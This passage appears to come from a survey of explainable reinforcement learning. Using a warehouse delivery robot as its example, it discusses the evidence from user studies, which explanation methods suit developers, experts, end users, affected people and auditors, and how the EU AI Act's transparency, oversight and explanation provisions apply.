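Testing the robot with a person who isn't wearing a vest would show whether it avoids people or vests. Gyevnar and Towers suggest a version of this test for user studies, in which participants say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. An owner who believes that the robot avoids people would say that taking off the vest makes no difference, but the robot would act differently. The test only reveals this mistake if the experimenter thinks to include the vest among the possible changes.

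Fidelity tests and user studies can't replace each other, because an explanation with perfect fidelity may be unreadable, and one that improves people's predictions may be wrong about the agent.

### How strong the evidence is

The experiments by Anderson and colleagues, Huber and colleagues, and Septon and colleagues had small groups of roughly 30 to 40 people each. With 32 people per group, a standard two-group comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. So when a study finds no effect, as Huber and colleagues did for saliency maps, there could still be a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

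The participants were mostly online workers and people recruited at a university, although finding faults is usually a developer's job. In the study by Towers and colleagues, half of the participants finished within about 14 minutes, during which they had to learn four unfamiliar kinds of explanation and answer 16 questions. Several said that the explanations or the task confused them. An engineer who used saliency maps every week might get more out of them. Lay participants are a better choice for studying products meant for the public, but even then, people who own a robot have more time and reason to learn how it behaves than study participants do.

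Most of the evidence also comes from games, often Ms. Pac-Man, which has familiar rules and a screen that shows almost everything that matters. The researchers also trained the agents to behave differently so that participants would have differences to find, but real agents may differ in less obvious ways.

In each of the four main comparisons, at least one researcher had helped develop a method being tested. Towers had worked on the two most accurate explanations in the goal study, and the task favoured explanations that look ahead. This doesn't mean the results are biased. For example, Huber and colleagues reported no significant benefit from a saliency method that Huber had developed. But independent teams have not yet repeated most of these experiments.

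Some findings have more support because they appear in several studies. Reward bars helped people describe an agent in the strategy game and identify agents' priorities in two other environments. Well-chosen scenes helped people judge Ms. Pac-Man agents in the original HIGHLIGHTS study and in Huber and colleagues' study of agents based on neural networks, but such scenes did not help in the driving study. Saliency maps helped little or not at all in most comparisons, and the Breakout experiment was the main exception.

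None of the four comparisons included a decision tree, a transition model or a list of subgoals, so they can't rank the five families. The study of TLdR, for example, tested whether people would choose landmarks as subgoals, but didn't test whether landmarks work better than reward bars. Rachum and colleagues say it is hard to apply two methods to the same problem because researchers often propose a method without defining exactly what it should explain. They recommend comparing different types of explanation in user studies with objective measures of success.

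## Who needs which kind of explanation?

The right explanation depends on what the reader has to decide. An engineer repairing the delivery robot can study a chart for a day, while a supervisor who may have to stop it has a few seconds. Researchers use the term "stakeholders" for people who have a reason to want an explanation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, Yanzhe Bekkemoen notes that some frameworks group stakeholders by role and others by expertise. The table groups them by the decision they face, and one person in a small company may face several.

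| Stakeholder | Decision | Question about the robot | Families that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to repair | Why does it enter the aisle when someone is there? | Feature importance, reward decomposition, transition models, trees |
| Domain expert | Whether it is ready for use | How does it behave at the end of a shift, when the aisles are busy? | Policy summaries, trees, transition models |
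| End user | Whether to rely on it or step in | Will it go around that person? | Policy summaries studied in advance, transition models |
| Affected person | Whether to accept what happened or complain | Why did it drive at me? | Reward decomposition, transition models, feature importance, trees |
| Auditor | Whether the evidence supports the owner's claims | Can the owner show that it never enters an occupied aisle? | Trees that control the robot, transition models |

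### What each decision requires

A developer often needs several explanations of the same mistake. Suppose the robot enters the short aisle while a person is in it, because it estimates the collision risk at 10% instead of 30%. Feature importance shows that the person lowers the aisle's value, so the robot has detected them. Reward bars show an expected collision penalty of 2 instead of 6, and the transition model shows the 10% estimate that caused the error. The developer now knows to collect more data on occupied aisles.

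Without these details, the developer might raise the collision penalty from 20 to 60. The robot would then take the long aisle, but for the wrong reason, and it would make needless detours wherever the risk really was 10%.

A domain expert, such as the warehouse's safety manager, can release the agent, train it further or change the task definition (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024, *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*). If the robot hesitates at one crossing, more training may help. If it regularly waits in front of a fire door, more training probably won't, because nothing in its reward discourages waiting there. To tell these cases apart, the manager needs to see whole deliveries and know how often each situation occurs. The manager may also think of situations that the developer missed, such as a visitor without a yellow vest.

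End users need most of their explanation before they start work. A supervisor who has studied a summary of the robot's weaknesses knows when to watch it closely. During a delivery, a short message such as "person ahead, taking the long aisle" is enough to show what the robot will do next. Bekkemoen recommends methods that announce an agent's next actions for people who work alongside robots, but finds few studies of decisions made under time pressure.

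People affected by a decision usually have no access to the agent and may never have agreed to deal with it. They need an explanation in everyday terms that they can check or dispute. Bekkemoen lists, as one desirable property, that an explanation contain only things the reader can change. This can go wrong when the reader is not at fault. If the robot had learned to avoid yellow vests instead of people, an injured visitor could truthfully be told that wearing a vest would have prevented the collision. The visitor could act on that advice, but the owner should repair the robot.

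An auditor also has to consider who made the explanation. An owner could show ten genuine clips of safe detours and leave out a collision. The auditor should therefore choose the test situations and run the agent independently. A decision tree lets the auditor check the robot's policy directly, and sometimes verify it by proof, but only if the tree controls the robot.

### Six questions and the recommended methods

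Bekkemoen organises recommendations by the question a stakeholder asks. The table adds an example for the robot and lists the recommended methods that earlier sections describe, plus generative models.

| Question | Robot example | Recommended methods |
|---|---|---|
| How does the agent work? | When does it generally make a detour? | HIGHLIGHTS for an overview, VIPER for more detail |
| What did it do, or what will it do? | Where will it go after the junction? | Policy graphs, including CAPS |
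| Why did it do that? | Why did it take the long aisle? | SARFA, attention maps, reward decomposition, trees |
| Why did it not do something else? | Why didn't it take the short aisle? | Reward decomposition, belief maps, trees |
| What would it do if something happened? | What if someone stepped into the aisle? | Generative models, causal graphs, trees |
| How can I get it to do something? | What must change for it to take the short aisle? | Generative models, causal graphs, trees |

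The generative models in the last two rows produce altered states, as GANterfactual-RL does. Bekkemoen warns that some of these states could never occur.

The review also separates explanations that include later consequences from those that don't. "Because a person is in the short aisle" and "because a collision is likely there" both explain why the robot took the long aisle, but only the second mentions a consequence. Feature importance and trees give explanations without consequences. Bekkemoen recommends reward decomposition or the belief maps of Yau and colleagues for explanations that include them.

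The best explanation depends on who is asking as well as on the question. The developer and the person in the aisle may both ask why the robot didn't choose another route. A chart showing +6 for collisions and −4 for time suits the developer, who knows what the units mean. The person in the aisle would need to hear that the robot weighed a 30% risk of hitting them against four extra steps.

Bekkemoen chose methods that had "stood the test of time", meaning that other researchers had extended them or used them as a standard for comparison. This filter is sensible, since repeated use tends to expose methods that don't work. But it favours older methods and those popular with researchers, so it may leave out a rarely extended method that a safety manager needs.

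### Four phases of an agent's life

Retzlaff and colleagues organise their advice by project stage, and they expect a project to return to earlier stages if there is a problem in evaluation. They distinguish between machine learning specialists, domain experts and end users.

| Phase | Users | Suggested explanations | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Specialists | Counterfactuals, answers to questions about the policy, decision rules | Fidelity |
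| Learning | Domain experts and specialists | Counterfactuals, text in the user's language, saliency maps | Fidelity, relevance, computing time |
| Evaluation | Domain experts and specialists | Policy summaries in text, rules or code; graphs | Fidelity, relevance, mental effort |
| Deployment | End users | Saliency maps, tree-shaped diagrams of similar items, boxes around objects, text, lights and sounds | Fidelity, relevance, mental effort, computing time |

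The running example is a robot that navigates a forest and identifies trees. During development, specialists can ask why it stopped and what it took for an obstacle. During learning, a domain expert tells it which paths are passable, and it slows down when it is uncertain to show the expert where it needs advice. During evaluation, the team orders it to go to an unreachable place to see how it handles a user's mistake, and compares policy graphs from different versions.

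The same person's needs change from phase to phase. A domain expert who is teaching the agent needs quick answers about single actions. When the same expert later has to approve the agent, a broad account of its behaviour is more useful. Retzlaff and colleagues warn that summaries that work on small examples may become too long at this point. A reader can check a policy described in ten blocks of code, but would find a hundred very difficult.

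Some of the proposed measurements are easier to take than to interpret. Retzlaff and colleagues suggest estimating mental effort from an explanation's size, for example by counting its features or the steps along a tree path. A bare Q-value would be rated very easy to understand by this measure, although it would mean nothing to most supervisors. For relevance, they propose asking users, which records their opinions but doesn't test whether the explanations improve their decisions. They list computing time under "performance", so a high performance score doesn't measure the agent's return.

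This scheme has no separate category for affected people or auditors. It includes bystanders in the forest, but mainly as people the robot should warn with lights or sounds. These warnings can prevent accidents, but someone who has already had one needs an explanation of what went wrong.

### Saliency maps for the people least able to check them

Retzlaff and colleagues list saliency maps among the explanations for end users at deployment, but in their comparison of methods they warn that these maps can mislead people and create false trust. They also advise caution with the maps in the evaluation phase, because a map shows what an agent looks at but not how it uses that information, and people tend to read their existing beliefs into it.

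This caution is for specialists and domain experts, who can test an impression by changing the scene and running the agent again. A supervisor on the warehouse floor can't run that test, and if a map highlights the person in the aisle, will probably assume the robot will avoid them. But the faulty robot could produce the same map just before driving into them.

In experiments with lay participants, saliency maps mostly helped little or not at all, which counts against making them the standard explanation for end users. The recommendation has some support, because end users need explanations that are quick and easy to take in, and a highlighted image can meet that need. It could reasonably show that the robot has detected something, but a box around the person, which Retzlaff and colleagues also suggest, shows this more clearly and is less likely to be mistaken for a reason.

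### How far the advice rests on tests

Bekkemoen describes three levels of testing, proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim:

- Functionally grounded tests involve no people and measure properties such as fidelity or length.
- Human-grounded tests use real people but simplified tasks, such as online workers judging a game.
- Application-grounded tests use the intended people and their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.

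Only the last level directly tests a claim such as "domain experts should get policy graphs". It also requires the most resources, and Bekkemoen finds that most studies use only the first level. Of the 18 studies of readable agents in the review, 2 included any user study.

Both sets of recommendations therefore depend heavily on their authors' judgement. Bekkemoen derives answers from what each method produces. A tree can show what would have led to another action, but a safety manager might not find that answer in it. Retzlaff and colleagues adapted their phases from general models of software and machine learning projects, and they call their article a position paper as well as a survey. Their table is a reasoned proposal that they did not test by giving different explanations to specialists, domain experts and end users.

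The evidence is somewhat better for developers. Bekkemoen describes DQNViz, a program that shows how an agent's Q-values change during training and which actions it takes in each episode. Its makers designed and evaluated it with deep learning experts, its intended users. Experts also helped with DRLViz, a similar program for agents with a memory. Both are dashboards for exploring an agent and don't belong to any of the five families. The faults developers found with reward bars are further evidence, but those developers were studying their own agents with their own method.

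Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) argue in *xSRL* that most methods aim to increase end users' trust and neglect the developers who have to repair an agent. For each action of a finished policy, their method estimates the reward from the task and the future penalty for breaking safety rules. At the occupied junction, with collisions counted separately, the short aisle would have a task value of 6 and a risk of 0.3, while the long aisle would have a task value of 2 and no risk. The method adds these values to a CAPS graph and marks each action as motivated by the task or by safety, so taking the long aisle would count as a safety decision.

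A developer can then list the states in which the policy chooses an action whose risk exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 0.2, the list would include the occupied junction for the faulty robot but not for the robot that takes the long aisle. Shefin and colleagues used their graphs to plan attacks on a trained agent. At an attack rate of 50%, the attacks reduced the agent's safety by about 72%. They then added a safety shield and a safe backup policy, which significantly improved the agent's safety without retraining it.

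This is a useful demonstration of a debugging process, but it is weaker evidence that other developers would find faults faster. The user studies measured how well people understood the policies and whether they could pick the safer of two agents. People understood the new graphs about as well as ordinary CAPS graphs. As with any post-hoc reward chart, "safety" may not be the reason the agent acted.

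Among tests of the methods in earlier sections, the most relevant to domain experts involved eight experienced strategy-game players, who predicted an agent's actions better with causal graphs than with feature importance. However, the players did not have to decide whether the agent was ready for use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three provisions of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 directly concern explanations. They apply to high-risk systems, a legal category based on a system's purpose rather than how it learns. A provider develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer, such as the warehouse company, uses it in its work.

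| Provision | What it requires | What the five families could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, transparency to deployers | The deployer can interpret the system's output and use it properly. Instructions describe its capabilities, limits and known risks. | Summaries of normal and risky behaviour, predicted collision rates, a tree's rules, and reward bars or feature scores for single choices |
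| Article 14, human oversight | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, notice faults, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. | Summaries for training supervisors, forecasts of what happens next, reward bars or feature scores for unusual choices, and rules to compare with what the robot does |
| Article 86, explanation of individual decisions | An affected person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. | The path through a tree, reward bars, feature scores, and the predicted results of the alternatives |

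The Act doesn't prescribe any of these families of methods. A provider could meet much of Article 13 with test results and a well-written manual. Article 14 also calls for means of intervention, such as a stop button, which no explanation can replace. It mentions the danger of over-reliance too, so an explanation that only makes supervisors more confident could work against its purpose.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, changed the dates in the Act. According to an independent online guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the change took effect on 27 July and delayed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for products under Annex I. Articles 13 and 14 will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include some systems for managing workers, and from 2 August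 2028 to products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the same delay may not cover it, and a company should check its date in the amended Article 113.

Whether the delivery robot is high-risk would depend largely on whether its learned policy counts as a safety component under the rules for machinery, which the regulation of 8 July also amended. Using reinforcement learning does not on its own make the robot high-risk.

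Article 86 covers only decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of certain Annex III systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who merely had to step aside for the robot would have no claim, but a worker could have one if they lost shifts because the company used a learning agent to assign work according to each person's past speed.

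For that worker, reward bars could show that the agent put speed ahead of distributing shifts evenly, and a tree could show the cutoff that the worker missed. If the tree only imitated the agent, the company would first have to check that it matched the agent in this case. Neither explanation would show whether a manager had reviewed the recommendation or simply accepted it, so the company would also need a record of how its staff used the system.
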